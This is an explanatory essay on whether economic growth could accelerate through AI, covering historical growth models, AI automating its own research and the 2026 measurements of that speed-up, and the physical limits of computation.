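Christiano still leans towards continuous acceleration because a hyperbola needs fewer constants than three exponentials, and because growth clearly sped up after 1500, when the data are better. Garfinkel replies that hunting, farming and industrial societies grew in such different ways that jumps between them are easy to believe. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* describes the record as a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration. For the period before 1500, it is safer to call the fit ambiguous.

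The choice between Hanson and Roodman matters less for forecasting than it seems because, as Roodman points out, Hanson's growth modes also lead to a singularity if they continue. If each mode is more than a hundred times faster than the last and lasts for a similar number of doublings, all the remaining modes fit into a finite time. Under Garfinkel's alternative, by contrast, growth has jumped only once in the well-documented past, which leaves almost no historical basis for predicting a second jump.

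### Has growth already peaked?

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's essay *The future of growth* (2017), Vinding makes the case that peak growth is behind us. World output grew by almost 6% in 1965 and has doubled three times since, but growth had fallen to about 3.5% by 2012. Earlier in history, three doublings had always brought faster growth, apart from brief fluctuations. In a speculative projection, Vinding assumes that growth falls after 1965 roughly as it rose before.

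| Year | Output (trillions of 1990 dollars) | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.1 | 2.5% |
| 1931 | 2.3 | 3.8% |
| 1965 | 9.1 | 5.9% |
| 1997 | 36 | 4.0% |
| 2012 | 72 | 3.5% |
| 2037 (projected) | 144 | 1.8% |
| 2082 (projected) | 288 | 1.0% |
| 2162 (projected) | 576 | 0.5% |
| 2992 (projected) | 2,304 | 0.13% |

The historical figures aren't fully consistent. Doubling from 36 to 72 in 15 years requires growth of 4.7% a year, more than the rate listed for either date. Roodman's series, also in 1990 dollars, doesn't reach 72 until about 2019. It also shows growth far below its 1965 rate, averaging about 3.7% a year since 2000, so the slowdown is real even though the dates of the doublings are uncertain.

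Vinding admits that the data contradict exact symmetry. The three doublings before 1965 took 65 years and the three after it took 47, or about 54 with Roodman's later date. He suggests that poorer countries catching up with richer ones may have kept recent growth high, since advanced economies were growing at only 1.2% to 2% around 2012. He also allows that Hanson's new mode could still arrive. He concludes that it would be overconfident to put the probability of growth ever being faster than today above about 90%. That seems right, and it is compatible with thinking that faster growth is likely.

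Population growth has roughly halved since its peak, which accounts for about one percentage point of the 2.4-point fall in economic growth in Vinding's figures. The rest comes from slower growth in income per person, which fell from almost 4% a year to around 2.5%. World growth peaked partly because countries such as Japan were catching up with the technological frontier, growing at rates that no country already at the frontier has sustained for long. In the United States, income per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, with no lasting acceleration. Together with slowing population growth, this leads to what Roodman calls the inside view, in which world growth settles at 2.5% or less this century.

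In Vinding's projection, the growth rate has peaked but output keeps rising, and it is 32 times larger in 2992 than in 2012. Output increases by about $3 trillion every year because the projection mirrors past growth. If the growth rate used to rise in proportion to output, its mirror image falls in inverse proportion, and a growth rate that halves whenever output doubles adds the same amount each year.

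Some evidence suggests that productivity rises by steady amounts instead of steady percentages, so its percentage growth rate falls as its level rises. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) found this pattern across countries and periods in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given quantity of labour and capital. However, *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) found that the steady amounts became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. A slow decline in percentage growth can therefore last for generations and then end with a new technology.

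Vinding's later essay gives more reasons to expect slow growth. Most long-range economic projections show growth declining, new ideas seem to require more research than before, and some technologies are near physical limits. Electric motors, for example, are already about 90% efficient, so they cannot become ten times more efficient. His claim that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had stopped growing after 2018 has not held up. His other arguments are good reasons to expect slow growth as long as people do most of the work.

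### How AI could restart the acceleration

Economists usually build steady growth into their models. In the standard model, which Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, part of each year's output pays for new machines and buildings. But the workforce and technology grow at fixed rates that the modeller chooses, so growth can't keep accelerating. Roodman found that if output also feeds back into labour and technology, steady growth almost never happens, and the economy either explodes or decays.

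He illustrates the explosion with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it doubles all four inputs. Twice as many workers with twice as much equipment would double output, and doubling the level of technology would double it again, to 4. The economy then has four times as much to invest, so it adds four units to each input instead of one, raising each from 2 to 6. Output rises ninefold, to 36. Output grows by a larger factor in each generation than in the one before.

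After the demographic transition, more output no longer produced more workers. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, favours growth models in which ideas get harder to find and steady growth needs a growing population. These models fit the lack of acceleration since about 1880. They also imply that growth would accelerate if more output produced more workers again.

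AI could restore this link because an economy can buy machines with its output. Suppose machines could do every job, and let K be the value of all of them. Each dollar of machines produces A dollars of output a year, owners reinvest a share s of the output, and a fraction δ of the machines wears out. Then

dK/dt = sAK − δK

and the growth rate is sA − δ. If each dollar of machines produces 50 cents a year, owners reinvest 40% and a tenth of the machines wear out, the economy grows by 10% a year. If better technology doubles A, growth rises to 30%.

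While A stays constant, growth is only exponential, however fast it is. It becomes hyperbolic if a larger economy does more research and the research raises A quickly enough, which depends on the returns to research. Machines could therefore replace workers without speeding up invention.

Davidson's full report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Open Philanthropy, 2021), defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year and finds no good reason in economics to rule it out this century. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra had earlier defined transformative AI as AI that raises world growth to 20–30% a year. Open Philanthropy reports that she puts the probability of this by 2100 at about 80%. Roodman's model implies a 50% chance of growth of at least 30% a year by 2043, but that figure deserves less weight because the model overpredicts present growth.

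Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments about explosive growth in 2023. They judged it plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but thought that high confidence was unwarranted. Their conclusion depends mostly on how broad that replacement is, because an AI that can do most jobs may have a far smaller effect than one that can do all of them.

### The tasks that machines can't do

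Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argue that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on essential tasks that are hard to improve, which Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call weak links. For example, a factory with unlimited free design work still has to wait for parts, and a hospital with perfect diagnosis still needs someone to perform operations.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At σ = 0 the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions. Let xᵢ be the amount of task i relative to today, and wᵢ its share of the economy today. For σ = 0.5, output Y relative to today is

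1/Y = w₁/x₁ + w₂/x₂ + …

If machines make 80% of tasks infinitely productive while the amount of the other 20% stays the same, the automated terms fall to zero, leaving 1/Y = 0.2, so output rises only fivefold. If they make those tasks only ten times as productive, output rises 3.6-fold. That is already most of the possible gain, and further improvements to the machines can raise output by at most another 40%.

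For any σ below 1, the largest possible rise is (1 − f)^(−σ/(1−σ)), where f is the automated share.

| Share automated | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.7 | 5 | 625 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 100 | 100 million |

There is no ceiling if σ is 1 or higher. Small differences in σ therefore separate a moderate boom from an explosion, and nobody knows the value of σ for an economy in which machines do most of the work.

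The fivefold figure also assumes that displaced workers don't move to the remaining 20% of tasks. If they could all do so and work equally well there, five times as much of that work would get done, and output would rise 25-fold. Many would need years of training, so the actual gain would probably be between fivefold and 25-fold. Whatever its size, it would raise growth only until the transition ended. A fivefold gain spread over thirty years would add about 5.5% a year, roughly matching the 1960s peak even without other growth.

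Machines may also take over the remaining tasks. At σ = 0.5, the ceiling doubles each time the remaining share halves. If that share shrinks by a tenth every year, the ceiling rises by about 11% a year, which is fast but still exponential. An explosion requires the share to shrink at an ever faster rate, and only full automation removes the ceiling.

This reply is convincing for mental work that AI can't do yet but faces no obvious barrier to doing eventually. It is weaker for tasks that need scarce land or energy, that the law reserves for people, or that customers want a person to do. Vinding argues that even a million times as many programmers would soon run into shortages of hardware and power. History also gives the objection some support. Machines have taken over most of the farm and factory work that people did in 1820, yet US income per person has kept growing at about the same rate.

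One way to test how easily machines substitute for other inputs (σ) is to see how spending responds to prices. If the price of computing falls by three quarters and σ is 2, spending on computing rises fourfold relative to spending on other inputs, because businesses replace so many of those inputs with computing. If σ is 0.5, relative spending halves, and the other inputs hold back the economy even though computing is cheap. If a growth explosion is approaching, productivity should also grow faster and a larger share of income should go to the owners of capital.

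The economist William Nordhaus looked for such signs and, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk, concluded that the economy did not appear to be approaching a singularity, though he didn't rule one out eventually. The slow growth of world output fits his conclusion, but his analysis predates today's AI systems, and a growth explosion would show up late in totals for the whole economy. An automated sector that makes up 1% of the economy and doubles every year adds only about one percentage point to growth. Three years later, it adds about seven if no weak link has slowed it.

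## AI systems that do AI research

A company can run more AI researchers by buying more computers or by making its software more efficient. Improving software is faster, because copying a better program takes almost no time. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson describe a future in which AI takes over AI research and software improvements alone keep progress accelerating. If such a software intelligence explosion is possible, a shortage of chips wouldn't stop AI from becoming extremely powerful very quickly.

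### When does the feedback accelerate?

Let A be the efficiency of AI software. If A doubles, training a model to a given level takes half as much computing. Let S be research effort, such as the number of researchers. Economists often assume that A grows at the rate

(dA/dt) / A = c·S^p·A^(−b)

where c is a constant. The exponent p measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent b measures how much harder ideas become to find as software improves, like β in the model of a shrinking population.

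While people do the research, S grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI instead does all of it on a fixed stock of computers, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. S is then proportional to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(p−b). This is the hyperbolic equation with ε = p − b, so growth accelerates only if p is greater than b.

Each doubling takes 2^(b−p) times as long as the one before. If p = 0.6 and b = 0.4, that is 0.87 times as long, and infinitely many doublings would fit into about 7.7 times the length of the first. If the first takes seven and a half months, roughly the recent pace, A becomes infinite in just under five years. If instead p = 0.4 and b = 0.6, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last, so progress continues but slows. So in this model, even complete automation of research doesn't guarantee Good's intelligence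 explosion.

It is hard to measure p and b separately, but their ratio is easier. When A grows at a steady rate, the growth in effort must exactly cancel the growth in difficulty, which means that

p/b = growth rate of A / growth rate of S

This ratio, called the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. The feedback accelerates if the ratio is above 1.

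### Are ideas getting harder to find?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the effective number of researchers working on it. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Sustaining that doubling takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research productivity in the semiconductor industry has fallen by about 6.8% a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017). Bloom and his coauthors also found declines in every other area they studied.

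Ideas get harder to find whenever b is above zero, but an intelligence explosion requires only that b be below p. The 18-fold increase in research effort is a little over four doublings. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* counts 25 doublings of chip density over roughly the same period, so the returns to research were about 6. If denser chips could have done the chip research themselves, with computing power replacing researchers one for one, progress would have accelerated strongly.

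Equitable Growth also objects to the word "harder". The latest doubling took density from 32 million to 64 million times its 1970 level, and we would expect that to take more people than the first doubling did. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't affect the ratio.

The returns seem to be lower for AI software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from an estimate that software efficiency triples every year. Research effort has also roughly tripled every year, since the staff of the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. That makes the returns to research about 1, which is the border between acceleration and slowdown.

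Other estimates of software progress fall on both sides of the border. The table assumes that research effort triples every year in each case.

| Estimated yearly gain in software efficiency | Returns to research |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (training small models) | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold (training the largest models) | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 |

More data on how much computing each new model takes to train would help, but little has come out since 2024. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress costs more than the last and that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* This again implies that b is positive but doesn't show whether it is larger than p.

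METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, studied a contest, with good public records, to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements made the training 33 times faster. Interviews with two leading contributors, and separate estimates by an AI model, suggested that a 1% gain took about 16 hours of work. At that rate, the full speedup took around 5,600 hours, or about three years of work for one person. Most of the time went into ideas that failed. This average doesn't show whether later gains took longer than earlier ones, so it doesn't give a value for b.

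METR then had six AI models try to improve on the record from March 2026, with a budget of up to $10,000. They contributed little, whereas people at METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour would have gained about 4% for the same money. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI research agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot can quickly strip the lower branches, but that is little evidence of how well it will do higher up the tree.

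### Would AI researchers run out of hardware?

AI researchers mostly test ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. In 2024, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing for the final training of models it released, according to an estimate that Cunningham and his coauthors cite. Most of the rest went into experiments. A million AI systems doing this research would have to share the same machines.

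*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) asks how much faster AI would progress with a million AIs that are each better than the best human researcher, and notes that experts disagree wildly. The answer depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing, the same σ that determines how much weak links hold back the wider economy. Suppose labour makes up a third of research costs and computing the other two-thirds. If labour becomes free and unlimited while hardware stays the same, research effort rises at most 1.1-fold at σ = 0.25, 1.5-fold at σ = 0.5 and fivefold at σ = 0.8.

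If the million AIs provide a thousand times as much research labour, and only labour matters, progress becomes about 63 times faster at p = 0.6. At σ = 0.5, progress becomes less than 1.3 times faster. S then stops rising in proportion to A, and p > b no longer guarantees an explosion.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from the way AI companies responded to changes in the relative price of labour and computing. Cunningham and his coauthors, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the result inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If small experiments reliably show what will work in a large model, better software lets the same hardware run a growing number of useful experiments, but this isn't true if researchers have to test ideas at close to full size.

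Some evidence supports the pessimistic view. Software progress seems to have been faster for large models than for small ones, so it may depend on continued growth in computing. Cunningham and his coauthors describe an extreme version in which capability equals the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where A is the level of software and T is the computing used for training. With T fixed, better software stops helping once A reaches T. But they add that companies may have found improvements for large models because they were looking for them, and might have found others if hardware had stopped growing.

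The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more optimistic about AI systems as researchers. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple addition to solving famous open problems in about three years. In both fields, AI can practise thousands of times on problems with checkable answers. He also estimates that an AI working ten times as fast as a person, day and night, would do about 50 times as much work in a week. This is a good argument that AI will become very good at AI research, but a weaker one for a 50-fold speed-up, because testing an idea in AI research can require several days of training a model, while checking a proof does not.

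A direct test would be more informative than further argument. Cunningham and his coauthors suggest that AI companies randomly give some teams extra researchers and others extra computing power. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

### What did AI companies measure in 2026?

In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research work as of August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Naam points out in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the tasks in Anthropic's chart but completes none of them fully on its own. These figures measure how the company divides up its work, so Claude could lead a much larger share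 without the research going much faster.

OpenAI announced in its September report *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that take a few days, under human direction. Its researchers find AI useful. A chart from the report, which Willison (2026) reproduces, shows the median researcher's spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August.

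Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, draws the opposite lesson from the same report. OpenAI's models succeeded without help only 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. They succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and did no better in July than on average for the year so far. On METR's benchmark of coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about three hours. Naam concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder than benchmarks suggest.

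He accepts that the two sets of tasks aren't really comparable. Researchers may also give better models harder problems, which would hide some of the improvement. An assistant that often needs help can still save a lot of time. These data are therefore stronger evidence against full automation in the near future than against AI speeding up research.

METR published the most direct measurement of how fast AI models are improving on 5 November, after 11 weeks inside Anthropic with access to internal data and staff. Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Allowing for other sources of error, METR thinks the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic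 no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses, with great uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of it, which alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. People still direct the research and use AI mainly as an assistant, but METR sees "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon", as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

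Anthropic's earlier estimates were lower. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a technical document published with the model. The later card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models. Mowshowitz writes that, based on the public models alone, one could still argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress.

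Those unreleased models make the result more informative but harder to check. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that this makes the work harder to verify, but says that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. METR adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate progress, and that growth may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. I trust the direction of the change more than the exact number.

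Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, and they are hard to reconcile with its own measurement. If the speed of progress scales with research effort to the power p = 0.6, twelve times the effort would make progress 4.4 times as fast. Users may be overestimating the benefit, or hardware and other bottlenecks may be preventing most of it from speeding up progress.

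### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, much like the one for epidemics. Above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles, and below 1 its effects die away. Progress can be rapid even when the number is below 1, so a faster pace doesn't prove that improvement has become self-sustaining. The number can also pass 1 before any acceleration is visible.

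Cunningham and his coauthors estimate how close the feedback from AI systems doing AI research is to an acceleration that needs no extra people or computers. On the Epoch index, a model gains about 6.5 points when software efficiency rises 2.7-fold. If each point makes research about 15% more productive, 6.5 points compound to raise research effort roughly 2.7-fold. If the returns to research are 1, this is just enough to produce another 2.7-fold gain in efficiency, so 15% per point is the threshold for the acceleration.

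They estimate the actual figure at about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required an almost twelvefold gain.

The result is sensitive to its assumptions. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, the returns to research are 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the actual figure of 9%. If engineers became only twice as productive, the actual figure falls to about 4%. The actual figure is also an average over more than a year, and the authors expect the benefit per point to be rising. Naam thinks the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the central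 figures here imply that less than a doubling would be enough.

The evidence so far shows an acceleration at Anthropic, but it is unclear whether that acceleration sustains itself. Across the industry, the Epoch index has risen quickly and steadily since growth sped up in early 2024. The index rises by a roughly constant amount each time computing is multiplied by the same factor, so a steady rise corresponds to exponential growth in computing and software efficiency combined. METR's result could be a one-time switch to a faster exponential or the beginning of hyperbolic growth, and a single year of data is not enough to tell which.

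More than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's cofounder Jack Clark, argue that governments should prepare for an intelligence explosion before it is clear whether one will happen. Their September paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, warns that the opportunity to act may close once an explosion starts, according to the Israeli news site Srugim. They call for companies to report their progress in automating research, for independent auditors to work inside those companies, and for limits on how much AI systems may improve in a given period. They expect that within the next few years AI will be able to automate research projects that now take months. This is a forecast, but the possibility that an explosion could start unnoticed is a good reason to prepare early.

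### How far could an explosion go?

Software can't improve forever on fixed hardware, because any task takes at least some computation. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) therefore had to assume how far the software that starts an explosion is from the most efficient software possible. They asked various people how far efficiency could rise beyond that of the human brain, and had others review the guesses. In a later comment, one of them calls these limits "especially speculative" and agrees that a wider range would be fair, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

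The distance affects the size of an explosion much more than its duration. This table shows how long it takes to reach a given efficiency gain, in multiples of the first doubling time.

| Gain in efficiency | p = 0.6, b = 0.4 | p = b | p = 0.4, b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousandfold | 5.8 | 10 | 20 |
| Millionfold | 7.2 | 20 | 101 |
| Trillionfold | 7.7 | 40 | 1,715 |

In the accelerating case, going from a millionfold to a trillionfold gain takes less than half as long as the first doubling. The table uses constant values of p and b, but b must eventually rise as software approaches its limit and improvements run out.

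Some parts of the software will reach their limits early. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, better programming can at most double its speed. If two processes each use half the computing and AI can improve only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double, even if the improved process ends up needing no computing at all. Cunningham and his coauthors expect such bottlenecks to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows until AI learns to improve the remaining part.

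The time it takes to develop each new model sets another limit. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that faster-than-exponential progress would probably end when this time can't get any shorter. Suppose each model makes software twice as efficient, and that development takes 12 months, then 6, then 3, then 1.5, then one month for every later model. Growth then becomes exponential, although efficiency still rises 4,096-fold a year. If each model brings a bigger gain than the last, growth can stay faster than exponential, but efficiency never becomes infinite because only a finite number of models fit into any period.

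At 4,096-fold a year, even a trillionfold improvement takes less than three and a half years. After that, growth in AI would depend on building more and better computers, which takes factories, electricity and money as well as ideas.

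## Computing power and the physical limits of computation

Moore's law, the best-known trend in computer hardware, was proposed by the engineer Gordon Moore in 1965. He first expected chip density to double every year. The estimate later became 18 months to two years, and the industry kept to it for decades. People also use the name loosely to mean that computing power of any kind doubles about every two years. Nothing in physics guarantees this trend, which lasts only as long as engineers keep finding improvements.

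Computing power for AI has recently grown much faster, largely because companies have bought more chips. The growth rates in this table, except for Moore's law, come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources going into AI.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Energy efficiency of AI chips, 2010–2024 | 1.28-fold | 2.8 years |
| Moore's law | 1.4-fold | 2 years |
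| AI computing capacity added each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Largest AI data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Largest language-model training runs, since 2020 | 5-fold | 5 months |

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, and its size is measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). The largest known run on Epoch AI's list is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, though newer models may have taken more.

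The largest AI data centre is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, which was once the largest, has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips and cost about $35 billion.

Some of these growth rates may already have peaked. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since then. The Center on Long-Term Risk estimates that growth under Moore's law peaked around 1990 to 2005. The largest single machines show no such slowdown. Their performance doubled every nine months from 2019 to 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), and the data-centre record has been doubling slightly faster.

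### How efficient can silicon chips get?

A processor turns almost all its electricity into heat, so a fixed power supply can support more computing only if each operation uses less energy. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how far this can go for CMOS, the type of silicon circuit in nearly all of today's processors. In their model, the energy for one operation is

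E = Q·S + C·L·W·V²

The first term is the energy lost when S transistors switch, at Q joules each. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, and perhaps a tenth of them switch each time, so S is at least 30. Control circuits could raise S to 3,000.

The second term is the energy needed to charge W wires of average length L, where C is the capacitance per metre (the charge each metre of wire takes per volt) and V is the voltage. Wires are a growing part of the problem because shrinking them barely changes their capacitance per metre. Lowering the voltage helps a lot, since the energy depends on its square. Chips now run at about 0.7 volts, and Ho and colleagues take 0.1 volts as the lowest realistic value.

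Nobody knows these quantities exactly, so they repeated the calculation many times, each time drawing random values from a plausible range for each quantity. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. After adjusting for the H100's 16-bit arithmetic, this is about 207 times the efficiency of that chip, released in 2022. The uncertainty is roughly a factor of five either way, so the limit could easily be 40 or 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

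If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, chips will reach the central estimate of the limit around 2043. They would reach a limit of 40 times the H100's efficiency in 2036, and a limit of 1,000 times in 2049. Efficiency doubled every 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000, so its growth has already slowed.

The limit also sets a minimum price for computing. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, and five years of electricity for it costs about $3,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If chips were free and as efficient as the central estimate allows, the same amount of computing would take about $15 of electricity, 2,200 times less than the total cost today. Only cheaper electricity could lower the price further.

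The estimate covers conventional digital chips and leaves out analogue computing, optical connections and carbon nanotubes. One of these could replace silicon, as Kurzweil's chain of S-curves requires, but none has done so yet.

### Landauer's limit and reversible computing

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer found a minimum that applies to any material. Erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

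E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule could erase about 3.5 × 10^20 bits. A 4-bit operation on the best silicon chip that Ho and colleagues consider likely would still use as much energy as 74,000 erasures at that minimum.

Part of this gap exists because transistors must be reliable. Random thermal motion can easily flip a bit protected by so little energy, and Ho and colleagues think a dependable transistor needs 10 to 100 times more. The rest of the gap comes from the wires and from the number of transistors in each operation.

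*Energy requirements of the singularity* estimates that computers will reach Landauer's limit around 2048, assuming that efficiency doubles every 1.57 years. If it instead doubles every 2.7 years and each operation erases 30 bits, the H100's successors would reach the limit around 2073.

Landauer's argument depends on the fact that the basic laws of physics never merge two different states into one. Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before, so the information about its earlier value must move into the random motion of molecules, which is heat. Flipping a bit loses no information, because the old value can be worked out from the new one.

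In 1973, Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation using only steps that lose no information. The Toffoli gate, for example, takes three bits and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it becomes 1 only when the other two are both 1, which is the logical operation AND. The gate leaves the first two bits unchanged, so applying it again restores the original state. In principle, such a machine can draw energy from a battery for each step and return it afterwards.

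Landauer's limit restricts how much information a computer can erase, but not how much it can compute. In practice, a computer has to erase some information to remove errors and to set new memory to a known state before using it. Engineers have built reversible circuits that waste considerably less energy than conventional ones. But Ho and colleagues expect that processors would need a substantial redesign to use them, and the industry has about two decades to do this if efficiency is to keep growing past the silicon limit.

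### How fast could one kilogram compute?

The physicist Seth Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calculated the maximum speed of a one-kilogram computer with a volume of one litre, whatever its design. To flip a bit, a computer has to move from one physical state to another that is clearly distinguishable from it. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for this, which is shorter when more energy is available. A computer with total energy E can perform at most

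2E / πħ operations per second

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10^−34 joule-seconds. One kilogram contains mc², or 9 × 10^16 joules, so the maximum is 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Dividing the work among more processors doesn't help, because each one then has less energy and runs more slowly. Lloyd also estimated the maximum memory, about 10^31 bits.

This computer would have to convert all of its matter into energy, becoming a plasma at almost 600 million degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made only one error in every ten billion operations, removing the errors would take about 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the output of the Sun. It would therefore have to run well below its maximum speed.

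A computer made of ordinary matter is more realistic. A kilogram contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and could flip it 10^15 times a second, the computer would perform 10^40 operations per second. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* uses the effect of gravity on the accuracy of clocks to derive tighter limits than Lloyd's. They are lower by a factor of a thousand if the computer works on many bits in parallel, and by a factor of a billion if it works on them one at a time.

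Lloyd compared his maximum with a laptop of the time, which performed about 10^10 operations per second, and put the gap at 40 orders of magnitude. Closing it takes 40 / log₁₀2, or 133 doublings. At two years per doubling, that is 266 years, close to the 250 that Lloyd gives. If computing power grew fivefold a year, the rate at which training compute grows, it would take 40 / log₁₀5, or 57 years.

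| Ceiling for one kilogram | Doubling every two years | Fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matter (10^40 operations per second) | 199 years | 43 years |
| Lloyd's maximum (about 10^50) | 266 years | 57 years |

Training compute has grown fivefold a year mostly because companies use more chips and run them for longer. The computing power of each chip has improved much more slowly, so the faster column isn't a forecast for any single machine.

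### A limit for any civilization

A civilization that can't make its computers faster could still build more of them. *Universal Limits on Computation* (Krauss and Starkman, 2004) calculates how much information such a civilization could process in the entire future of the universe.

If the expansion of the universe continues to accelerate, galaxies more than about 14 billion light-years away recede faster than light, and nothing we send out can ever reach them. Krauss and Starkman imagined self-replicating machines that travel outwards at almost the speed of light, convert matter into radiation and beam the energy home. The radiation can return only from within half that distance, which contains an eighth of the volume. The expansion also weakens the radiation on its way back, so on average only an eighth of the energy arrives. A civilization can therefore collect 1/64 of the total, or about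 3.5 × 10^67 joules.

Erasing a bit takes less energy at a lower temperature, so the civilization should keep its computers as cold as possible. But an accelerating universe has a minimum temperature, because its horizon gives off faint radiation at about 3 × 10^−30 kelvin. Dividing the available energy by kT ln 2 at this temperature gives a limit of 1.35 × 10^120 bit erasures.

Krauss and Starkman conclude that Moore's law would reach this enormous number within 600 years. A rough calculation supports them. *Energy requirements of the singularity* estimates that the world's general-purpose computers perform about 10^20 operations per second in total. If each operation processes one bit, computers would use up the limit in about 610 years if the total doubles every two years, or in 133 years if it grows fivefold every year. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, Krauss later lowered his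 figure to less than 400 years, partly because computing power had already been growing exponentially for about a century.

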